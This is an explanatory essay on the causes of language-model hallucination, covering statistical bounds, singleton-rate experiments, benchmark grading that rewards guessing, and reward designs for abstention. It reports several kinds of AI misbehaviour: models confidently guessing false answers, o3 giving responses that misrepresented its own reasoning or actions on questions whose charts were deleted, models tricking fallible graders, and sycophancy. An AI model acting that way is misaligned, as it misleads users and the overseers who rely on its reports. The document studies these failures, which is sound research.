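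"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts with a set of plausible strings of text and divides it into valid strings, V, and errors, E. For example, "There are 2 D's in LADDER" is valid and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" is an error. "I don't know Zdan's birthday" also counts as valid. The paper assumes that the training text contains only valid strings.

Next they define a task called Is-It-Valid. A program sees a string and has to label it valid or an error. Half the time the string comes from the same source as the training text, and half the time it is an error picked at random. Any language model can serve as such a program. One computes the probability that the model gives to the string, and labels the string valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of strings that this classifier gets wrong is err_iiv. The share of errors in the text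 that the model itself produces is err. The two are related by

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Let A be the set of strings to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold. δ is the gap between how often the model produces strings from A and how often they occur in real text.

The formula follows from the two kinds of mistake the classifier can make. It can accept a false string, which happens when the model gives that string a probability above 1/|E|. The model then produces the string at least that often, so the classifier's mistake is also an error in the model's output. The classifier can also reject a true string because the model gave it a low probability. If such strings are common in real text, a model with a small δ must produce low-probability strings about as often. Hardly any of these can be true. At most |V| of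 them are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together the valid ones make up at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of the low-probability output is false. The formula includes a factor of 2 because true and false strings each make up half of the classifier's test.

Suppose the model has no information about a person's birthday and, for now, cannot abstain. There is one valid date and there are 364 errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them and is wrong only about the true date. That date makes up half the test, so the classifier's error rate, err_iiv, is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726 percent.

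This argument applies whether or not a model writes one word at a time. People often blame hallucination on word-by-word writing because they think a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with something. Kalai and colleagues reply that any way of assigning probabilities to whole documents can be rewritten as a way of assigning them word by word, so the order of writing makes no statistical difference. A particular network design may add errors of its own.

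### Why δ should be small

A model that always says "I don't know" is consistent with the theorem because its δ is large. If real authors abstain once in 1,000 times and the model always does, δ is 0.999 and the lower bound is negative. The bound is therefore informative only if δ is small for real base models.

Kalai and colleagues give a neat reason to expect that. Multiply the probabilities of all the high-confidence strings by a number s, then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. At s = 1, which is the model as it stands, the prediction loss changes at the rate

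$$\left.\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat p(A) - p(A)$$

Here p̂(A) is the share of the model's output that falls in A, and p(A) is the share of real text that does. The size of this difference is δ. Turning s down a little lowers the loss if the model produces its high-confidence strings more often than they occur in real text, and turning s up a little lowers it if the model produces them less often. If the network is flexible enough to make these adjustments, neither one can lower the loss at a minimum, so δ is zero there. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala added that this holds at any local optimum, so the model need not be the best possible one.

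This is a weak kind of calibration, since even a model that gave every string the same probability would have a δ of zero. Anyone who has the training data can easily check it by taking a sample of real text and a sample of the model's output and comparing how much of each is above the threshold.

Most published evidence on real models concerns related measures. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning. But answering multiple-choice questions is very different from writing a biography. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested open-ended answers. They sampled many answers to each question and had another model reduce each one to its meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They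 used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. When base models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters answered in a word or a sentence, their confidence matched their accuracy well on four sets of questions. The match broke down after instruction training with reinforcement learning, and also when models reasoned step by step before answering.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation resembles the argument about s. If a model were right on only 60 percent of the questions on which it was 70 percent confident, it could lower its loss by moving some probability away from its most probable answers. To do that, it must be able to predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to give each answer. A model that is about to reason at length often can't. Their measure of calibration is not the same as δ, so their results are indirect support. But they suggest that pretraining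 produces calibrated answers to short factual questions, for which the theorem is most useful.

### Facts that appear only once

The general formula usually can't be used to calculate how often a model will err, because err_iiv is usually unknown. But err_iiv can be estimated for arbitrary facts, which are facts that can't be worked out from a rule, such as a stranger's birthday. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 isn't arbitrary, because anyone who understands numbers can see it without having read it. A model can learn an arbitrary fact only from its training text, so knowing how many such facts the text left out would help in estimating err_iiv.

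Alan Turing found a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a collector has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the collection. The collector can take each butterfly out in turn and check whether its species appears among the other 99. For 20 of the 100 it doesn't, so the chance that the next butterfly caught belongs to a new species is roughly 20 percent. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

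Kalai and Vempala applied the estimate to language models, at first only for text produced without any prompt. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to answers of "I don't know". They call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the total number of training examples. (Kalai and Vempala's word for a fact that appears once is "monofact".) With a probability of at least 99 percent,

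$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. For birthdays the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The third depends on the amount of data. It is 0.12 for a million training examples and 0.005 for a billion. So if the singleton rate for birthdays is 20 percent and the data are plentiful, a calibrated base model should get at least about 19 percent of birthday questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues round this to 20. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so nobody can raise the bound by much.

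The singletons matter because they indicate how many birthdays never appeared in the training text. The errors need not fall on the singletons, since a model may well memorise a birthday that appeared in only one obituary. The theorem assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Einstein's birthday appears on many pages, and models rarely get it wrong. If users ask about obscure people disproportionately often, the error rate will be higher. The 20 percent figure is illustrative and was not measured from a real collection of text.

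Kalai and Vempala give reasons to think singletons are not rare, even in a collection that covers most of the web. Developers try to remove duplicate documents. In many natural distributions, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the sample grows. The web also has many posts, such as minutes of public meetings, whose contents nobody has repeated.

References to articles and books are different because authors and institutions want their publications to be found. Even a title that nobody cites appears on CVs, department pages and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason a model must invent references, although models were notorious for doing so. They suggest that limited capacity may be one cause, since a model's parameters must also store a great deal of other information.

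Court precedents are much more like article references than birthdays, because lawyers and judges cite the same ones repeatedly. The legal brief is therefore a poor example of the singleton theorem, although people often use both to explain the same thing. The general formula still covers the brief, because it applies whenever the model can't tell real cases from fake ones, whether a case was missing from the training data or appeared there fifty times and the model failed to retain it. If the problem is limited capacity, a larger model could do better without any new documents, though it still couldn't learn a birthday that nobody wrote down.

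### Errors with other causes

Weak models make errors even when the facts follow a pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model, which was standard in the 1980s and predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model has to give "her mind" the same probability after both, and likewise "his mind". However much text it is trained on, it will complete these sentences wrongly at least half the time.

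They put DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK in the same category. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer. Since the two models probably had similar training data, the difference seems to lie in how well each one suits the task. Kalai and Vempala had remarked earlier that mistakes on questions with a systematic answer may not count as hallucinations, because people usually call them errors of reasoning or arithmetic.

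Real training data also contain falsehoods, contrary to the theorem's assumption, and base models repeat some of them, such as conspiracy theories. These falsehoods should only raise the error rate above the bound. Kalai and colleagues don't analyze this formally, but they note that post-training reduces such errors.

Models also make errors on unfamiliar prompts. "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in the training text, and some models get it wrong. Finally, some questions have definite answers that no feasible amount of computation will produce. If a user asks a model to decrypt a message in a strong cipher but doesn't supply the key, the only useful reply is that the model can't do it.

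These causes call for different remedies. Reasoning helped R1 count letters, and cleaner training data would lead a model to repeat fewer conspiracy theories. Neither helps when a model is asked for a stranger's birthday, which it has to look up or decline to give.

### Experiments on the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments to test the prediction. (The journal lists Kalai and Vempala as the paper's reviewers.) They built training sets of 10,000 film facts, each giving an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often the facts repeated. They trained a bigram model, which predicts each item from the one before, on each set. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false statements in the model's output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent.

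The error rate rose with the singleton rate, as the theorem predicts. It could stay below 100 percent at the top end because the theorem's lower bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and miscalibration also rose in these models. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a good deal with the model and the data, and they treat the formula as a qualitative guide. Some of the rise in errors may also come from the weakness of the bigram model, which can combine two true facts into a false one, for instance by following a film's director with the genre of another film by the same person.

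They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on made-up biographies with singleton rates from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. Models trained on data with lower singleton rates again hallucinated less. In another test they held the singleton rate fixed and repeated some of the biographies to make the models miscalibrated. Repeating 5 percent of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucination in the smallest T5 model by roughly 40 percent. Late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and repetition at the start reduced their rate by only 8 to 10 percent. These mixed results are consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum hallucination rate. A miscalibrated model may hallucinate less than the singleton rate, but it isn't guaranteed to.

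In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on the largest models so far, to find out whether singletons might also be useful. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, two open models with roughly 20 and 12 billion parameters, to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. Here a singleton was a combination of elements that appeared once in the training set. The test materials first appeared in a database after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have read about them.

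Both models found more of the new materials when the singleton rate was higher. The same was true in a second field, DNA sequence editing. It was also true when the researchers kept the number of different chemical combinations fixed and changed only how many appeared once, so greater variety in the data can't be the whole explanation. When they tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same database snapshot as its training data, discoveries and hallucinations rose together.

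Uzunoglu and colleagues show that if a proportion γ of the model's plausible new proposals is true, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood at γ = 1/2, and one for every nine falsehoods at γ = 1/10. A chemist who can test proposals in a laboratory might accept nine failures for each new material, but nobody looking up birthdays wants nine wong answers for each right one. The count of discoveries is conservative because it excludes proposals that meet the requirements but differ from the recorded formula.

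Calibration mattered in these experiments too. When the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on the same reasoning examples three or five times instead of once, calibration error was higher when the singleton rate was higher, and the link between singletons and discoveries disappeared.

These results support the theory's account of how the quantities change together. But the experiments used toy models, or fine-tuned existing ones on a narrow set of facts. Testing the 20 percent prediction directly would require measuring the singleton rate in the trillions of tokens used to pretrain a large model and comparing it with that model's errors. None of the experiments did this, and commercial developers rarely release their pretraining data.

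### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers argue, on different grounds, that language models must hallucinate. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses an argument from the theory of computation that goes back to Georg Cantor. A language model is a computer program, and programs of this kind can be put in a numbered list, as can all possible questions. Suppose we define a "truth" in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

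The argument is valid, but it has little to do with hallucinations in legal briefs or about birthdays. Xu and colleagues chose the correct answers specifically so that the models would fail. They also count any output other than the single correct one as a hallucination, so even "I don't know" usually counts as one.

A model can also be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely hallucinate. Suppose users ask question k with probability 1/2^k, and a model gets every question after the twentieth wrong. It fails on infinitely many questions, but users ask one of them only about once in a million times. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. With suitable training methods and enough good data, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small, even though the model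 still fails on infinitely many questions. Their guarantee does not rely on patterns in the truth, so it may require far more data than anyone has. Still, they seem right that when a real model often hallucinates, the cause is its data or training rather than Cantor's diagonal argument.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, restate the case that hallucination is inevitable and add an argument from the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a model were wrong about only finitely many such cases, adding a table of corrections would produce a program that decides them all, which is impossible. So the model must be wrong infinitely often. But this proof only lets the model answer yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues object that refusing to answer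 "reveals incompleteness". It does, but a programmer who is told that the model can't tell whether a loop will end has not been given a false answer. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), despite its title, makes the same distinction and argues that "I don't know" shouldn't simply count as a wrong answer.

A more serious challenge comes from within Kalai and Vempala's own framework. Calibration may force models to hallucinate, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that giving it up is not enough to stop them. In their setting, any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. If it spreads that probability widely, most of it goes to falsehoods, because they far outnumber true statements. If it concentrates the probability on one unseen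 statement, that statement is almost certainly false, because the model has no way to choose a true one.

That last step depends on Das and Srivastava's assumption, taken from Kalai and Vempala, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data. This is about right for birthdays and lunches but badly wrong for anything that a model can work out. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that under the original assumptions no model could discover anything, even though models have recently helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework also has an odd notion of truth. If a model is trained on text from Wikipedia, any statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a hallucination, even if it is true.

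Their own experiment uses "hallucination" in a sense far from the ordinary one. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of new sentences in the output closely tracked the share of hallucinations. But the judges, human and AI, decided only whether a sentence could be a review. That test catches garbled sentences but not plausible false ones, such as praise for a terrible phone, so the experiment provides little evidence about invented facts.

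Even after this challenge, a trade-off remains between avoiding errors and producing a wider range of text. A model that only repeats what it has read makes no errors of this kind, but it can't produce anything new. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves an exact version of this trade-off for abstract languages, where a generator must produce valid strings after seeing only examples. For some collections of languages, a generator that hallucinates at a certain rate can cover a certain fraction of the valid strings, and no generator can cover more or hallucinate less.

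Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models." As a counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate, they describe a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to anything its database and calculator don't cover. The program never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of human text because people don't write like that. It would be of little use to most people, but the mathematics doesn't rule out a far more capable system that abstains whenever it would otherwise have to guess.

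A base model can't be that system, because the prediction loss would push it back towards guessing. Post-training uses other objectives and can give up calibration to the text. In his talk, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. He blames its persistence on tests that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

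## Why does later training leave models guessing?

In November 2025, the popular assistants ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek were asked "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report that all three were wrong and that none asked for context or admitted not knowing. These assistants were finished products, trained well beyond the stage of imitating web pages.

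Kalai and colleagues attribute this guessing to how developers score their models. Most tests of language models deduct nothing for wrong answers, and exams scored that way teach students to leave nothing blank. They point out on OpenAI's website that a blind guess at a stranger's birthday will occasionally earn a point, while "I don't know" never does. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know.

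### What a guess is worth

Binary grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues show (Observation 1) that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the question. The expected score of an answer is the probability the test-taker gives it. One of the finitely many possible answers is correct, so the test-taker must give at least one of them a probability above zero, and that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores 0.

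This shows which behaviour would score best, but it doesn't prove that training finds it. Binary grading can explain why a model answers at all, but not why it sounds so sure, because "probably B" scores the same as "B" on a multiple-choice test. The preferences of the people who rate answers may do more to explain the confident tone.

For abstention to be worthwhile, a wrong answer has to cost something. Suppose a test designer wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right, p, is above some threshold t. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), and it beats the zero for abstaining when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Setting L/(1 + L) equal to t and solving gives L = t/(1 − t). The expected score of an answer is then

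$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a model that is 30 percent sure of its answer, the sums come out as follows.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | Abstain |

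(The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the last penalty as 2.) Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses scores 30 points under binary grading and −180 under the strictest of these rules.

A tester can get the same effect by leaving wrong answers at 0 and giving t points for an abstention. If t is 0.5, a model with a 30 percent chance of being right scores higher on average by abstaining. Neither method is new. India's engineering and medical entrance exams have used penalties for wrong answers, as did the American SAT in earlier years, and candidates know the rule before they start. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty written into each question given to a model, which they call an open rubric.

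### Nine tests out of ten

Kalai and colleagues checked how common binary grading is by reviewing four prominent leaderboards, or public rankings of models, in June 2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine tests that other people wrote. The other two each use a single test. In SWE-bench, models repair real software, and in Humanity's Last Exam, they answer 2,500 expert-level questions. Of the ten tests used across the four leaderboards, nine had binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

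The tenth, WildBench, has an AI judge mark replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. It may still score an honest "I don't know" below a bluff, because its marking guide gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations. AI judges also mark some of the other tests, and they sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, which slightly increases the reward for bluffing.

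Ten tests is a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues picked them for their prominence. HELM contains hundreds, and a few reward models for not guessing. In one, the model must say who probably planted a bomb, given only that a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Abstaining also makes little sense on some of the nine, such as IFEval, which includes tasks like writing a summary of at least 300 words without commas. Still, the survey shows fairly clearly that a developer who wants a good headline score has no reason to teach a model to abstain.

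### From o1 to GPT-5

The earliest evidence that finished models behave as if they had learned this lesson is GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning, in results that Kalai and colleagues reprint. Calibration matters here because a model that can't tell a 30 percent guess from an 80 percent one can't apply a confidence threshold. But the GPT-4 comparison doesn't show that binary grading was the cause, since reinforcement learning also changed many other things.

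The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), a report on safety tests released with the models, compares the reasoning model o3 with the older o1. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 answered 59 percent of the questions correctly and o1 answered 47 percent correctly. But o3 hallucinated on 33 percent of the questions, and o1 on 16 percent. If these are all shares of the full question set, o1 left 37 percent unanswered and o3 left 8 percent, so for every 100 questions o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong.

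Under binary grading, o3 scores 12 points higher than o1. If each wrong answer loses a point, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26. The difference was smaller on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. There, o3 got 49 percent right and 51 percent wrong, while o1 got 47 percent right and 44 percent wrong. OpenAI noted that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false, and said that explaining this would take more research.

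Kalai and colleagues report that the small model o4-mini abstained on 1 percent of SimpleQA questions, answered 24 percent correctly and got 75 percent wrong. Its successor, GPT-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52 percent, answered 22 percent correctly and got 26 percent wrong. The older model therefore has the higher accuracy, but per hundred questions it gave only two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. It is the better model only for someone who benefits from a right answer more than about 25 times as much as a wrong answer harms them.

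To check whether GPT-5-mini, the newer model, had simply learned fewer facts, Kalai and colleagues ran it and o4-mini on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. They first used the questions as written, then added an instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question as written | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
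| GPT-5-mini, question as written | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini. It answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but got only about 6 more right, so roughly one in ten of the extra guesses succeeded. Without the instruction, it had been right on 43 percent of the questions it answered, and most of the questions it declined were ones it would have got wrong.

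OpenAI's larger model changed much less. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gpt-5-thinking answered 55 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40 percent incorrectly, leaving about 5 percent unanswered. In the same comparison, o3 answered 54 percent correctly and 46 percent incorrectly. But in real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing, gpt-5-thinking's rate of false claims was 65 percent lower than o3's, so tests made up of short questions don't fully show how often users encounter false claims.

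### Questions about pictures that weren't there

OpenAI also tested what its models do when they can't know the answer. It took CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and deleted all the charts. It classed a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or what the model had done. By that measure, 87 percent of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 9 percent of gpt-5-thinking's.

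OpenAI gives an explanation very close to that of Kalai and colleagues. Reinforcement learning can teach models to be overconfident, or to trick fallible graders, even when their internal reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. To counter this, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. Some coding tasks needed network access that the model didn't have, some tools returned error codes, and some requests had an essential part missing.

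The rate of deceptive responses fell from 47 to 17 percent on coding tasks and from 61 to 11 percent when browsing tools were broken. These tests closely resemble the training. For instance, OpenAI's example of a request with something missing is a question about an unavailable image. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a wider collection of unanswerable and badly posed questions. There the model abstained in 53 percent of the cases where it should have, up from 44 percent. The new reward seems to have made the model more honest in the situations it covered, and to have helped much less elsewhere.

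OpenAI has since retired o3 and o4-mini. It reran its deception tests on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of several successors to GPT-5, and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026. The older figures are still useful because they show how much a developer can change the same kind of behaviour within a single generation of models.

### One model, two rewards

Comparisons between commercial models can't isolate the cause, because a company changes many things at once between o4-mini and its successor. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, changed only the reward. They took Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and trained one copy with a binary reward and another with a three-way reward: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. (Their binary reward was +1 or −1, but this makes no difference, because the method compares each answer with the average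 of a group of answers to the same question.)

Suppose that the model attempts a question with probability a, that an attempt is right with probability p, and that a wrong answer costs λ. The average reward and its slope are

$$J(a)=a\,[\,p-\lambda(1-p)\,],\qquad \frac{dJ}{da}=p-\lambda(1-p)$$

With λ = 0 the slope is p, so training makes the model more likely to attempt any question that it ever gets right. With λ = 1 and p = 0.3 the slope is −0.4, so training makes it less likely to attempt the question. The arithmetic is the same as in the exam, but here it describes how training changes the model, and the change doesn't depend on the model detecting that it is being tested.

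Wei and colleagues trained the model on one set of questions, CRAG, and tested it on four sets, with and without documents retrieved by a search. These are the averages.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
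| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Without documents, the model trained with the binary reward never abstained and was wrong more often than before. Compared with the binary reward, the three-way reward led to 5.7 fewer right answers and 42.8 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5 percent of the time, while the one trained with the binary reward could hallucinate on nearly all of them.

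Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 imply confidence thresholds for answering of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. On CRAG with documents, the model abstained on 15.4, 24.0 and 33.7 percent of questions, and wrong answers fell from 26.9 to 19.4 to 15.8 percent. A model with 8 billion parameters answering quiz questions is very different from a commercial assistant, but I know of no cleaner demonstration that the marking scheme can produce the guessing.

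### Teaching facts the model doesn't know

Supervised fine-tuning, like reinforcement learning, can encourage guessing, because the person who wrote an example answer may know things that the model doesn't. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, which found that fine-tuning on new information can lower the hallucination rate at first and raise it later.

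One plausible reason is that training on an example affects the model in two ways. If the example gives 7 March as the birthday of a woman who did not appear in the model's earlier training data, the model becomes more likely to give that date for her. It also becomes more likely to answer any question about an unfamiliar person with a confident date, and this second effect applies far more widely.

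Wei and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned Llama on the correct answers to the CRAG questions. When it answered without documents, its share of wrong answers rose from 53.1 to 75.2 percent, and its share of right answers fell from 32.1 to 24.8 percent. They suspect that training Llama on answers it hadn't already learned led it to go beyond its knowledge.

Changing those examples can reduce wrong answers, but it can also teach a model to say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and, wherever all 256 were wrong, replaced the correct answer with "I don't know". Wrong answers fell to 33.5 percent, but right answers also fell, to 19.9 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained this way abstained 91.3 percent of the time and got 2.4 percent right, while the same model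 without this training got 83 percent right.

### When penalties backfire

Penalties in reinforcement learning can go wrong in a similar way, because a model's chance of being right changes as it learns. A model might solve one type of problem 30 percent of the time now but be able to reach 80 percent with practice. A penalty of 1 for wrong answers discourages it from trying now, so it may never get that practice.

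*KARL* (2026) describes this kind of collapse with the same +1, 0 and −1 rewards that worked for Wei and colleagues. Early in training, many groups of answers contain only errors and abstentions, where abstaining always scores above average. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) derives such collapses mathematically and presents them as a caveat to the proposal of Kalai and colleagues. Its proposed fix resembles a method that rewards correctness and also scores the model's stated confidence.

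The opposite failure occurs when a model hardly ever abstains at the start of training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward for abstaining worked on multiple-choice medical questions, though one model with 2 billion parameters went from never abstaining to always abstaining as the reward rose from −0.5 to 0.3. A model with 4 billion parameters did better, cutting its wrong answers from 32.5 to 10.3 percent while abstaining on 41 percent of questions. The method failed on open-ended questions because the model said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

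Two other groups adjusted the incentives to avoid both extremes. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with models that search for information, sets the reward for abstaining at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of success on that question, and lowers it if the model starts refusing too much. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an abstention the same full point as a correct answer. A model could then get a perfect score by never answering, but the trained model, Qwen3-8B, abstained on 55.2 percent of one set of factual questions and 27.5 percent of another, because a second term in the objective penalised it for moving far from its original behaviour. The outcome therefore depends on how the model behaved before this training and how far training lets it move, as well as on the reward.

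There is a case for keeping binary rewards. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) reports that training with penalties led to fewer correct submissions on reasoning problems, longer attempts, and more attempts that ran out of room. Under a binary reward, a group of answers that all fail does not push the model towards giving up. The paper proposes using binary rewards to teach the model to solve problems, and dealing separately with when it should withhold an answer. This seems sensible for mathematics, where practice helps, but it is less useful for facts such as a stranger's birthday, which a model can't learn through practice.

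### How much can the grading explain?

Models don't learn from the published scores of benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, and Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". But they argue that developers use the scores throughout development to choose data, network designs and training methods, and then to decide which model to release. Developers are therefore likely to pass over a method that reduces hallucination but lowers the headline score. They contrast this with the overuse of "Certainly" at the start of replies, which a developer can fix with one dedicated test because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on the other tests.

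Kalai and colleagues tested this kind of selection on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice, check whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. Accuracy fell for all four models, from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject the check. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the check raised all four scores, including Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.52.

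This makes the selection explanation believable, but it doesn't show how often developers have rejected such a method. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini with lower SimpleQA accuracy than its predecessor while the main leaderboards still used binary grading, which is evidence against a strong version of the explanation. The reward experiments are better evidence than the survey of benchmarks because their training objective is the binary score. But they don't show how the largest developers score abstentions in their own training.

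The incentive to guess also explains little about why a model gets something wrong with the right source in front of it. Suppose a user pastes in a contract with a notice period of 60 days, and the model, 95 percent sure of itself, says 30. It would have answered under any of the thresholds in the table above. Kalai and colleagues argue that binary grading still favours a guess whenever a search turns up nothing convincing, but they accept that searching may not help with miscalculations and other errors that contradict the prompt. In Wei and colleagues' tests with documents, the three-way reward also greatly reduced wrong answers. But retrieved documents can be irrelevant or false, and the averages don't separate errors caused by such documents from simple misreading, so the results don't show whether the incentive to guess contributes to misreading.

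Overconfidence also limits the remedy, because a model can follow a threshold only as well as it can judge its own chances of being right. When Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty for wrong answers in the question, the four models abstained more as it rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

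People may also not want to pay for an assistant that keeps saying it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that reducing hallucination often lowers accuracy and that this "impedes adoption", though they seem to mean adoption by developers, and they offer no figures on customers. They reply that the same model can guess or abstain as needed if somebody states the stakes. For example, GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2 to 1.5 percent when it was told to guess.

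But users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues admit, so the company has to choose a default. OpenAI's published guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't specify by how much, and the right amount depends on the question. A bad guess about what PGGB stands for wastes a minute, while a bad guess about how much weight a lift can carry could kill someone. Any single default will be too strict for the first question or too lax for the second.

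## What does training for approval produce?

Binary grading favours guessing because a guess is sometimes right. Much of post-training instead scores an answer by how much somebody likes it. People like accurate answers, but many also like being told they are right, and a model trained on their preferences can learn to tell them so. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

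### From a slight preference to a strong habit

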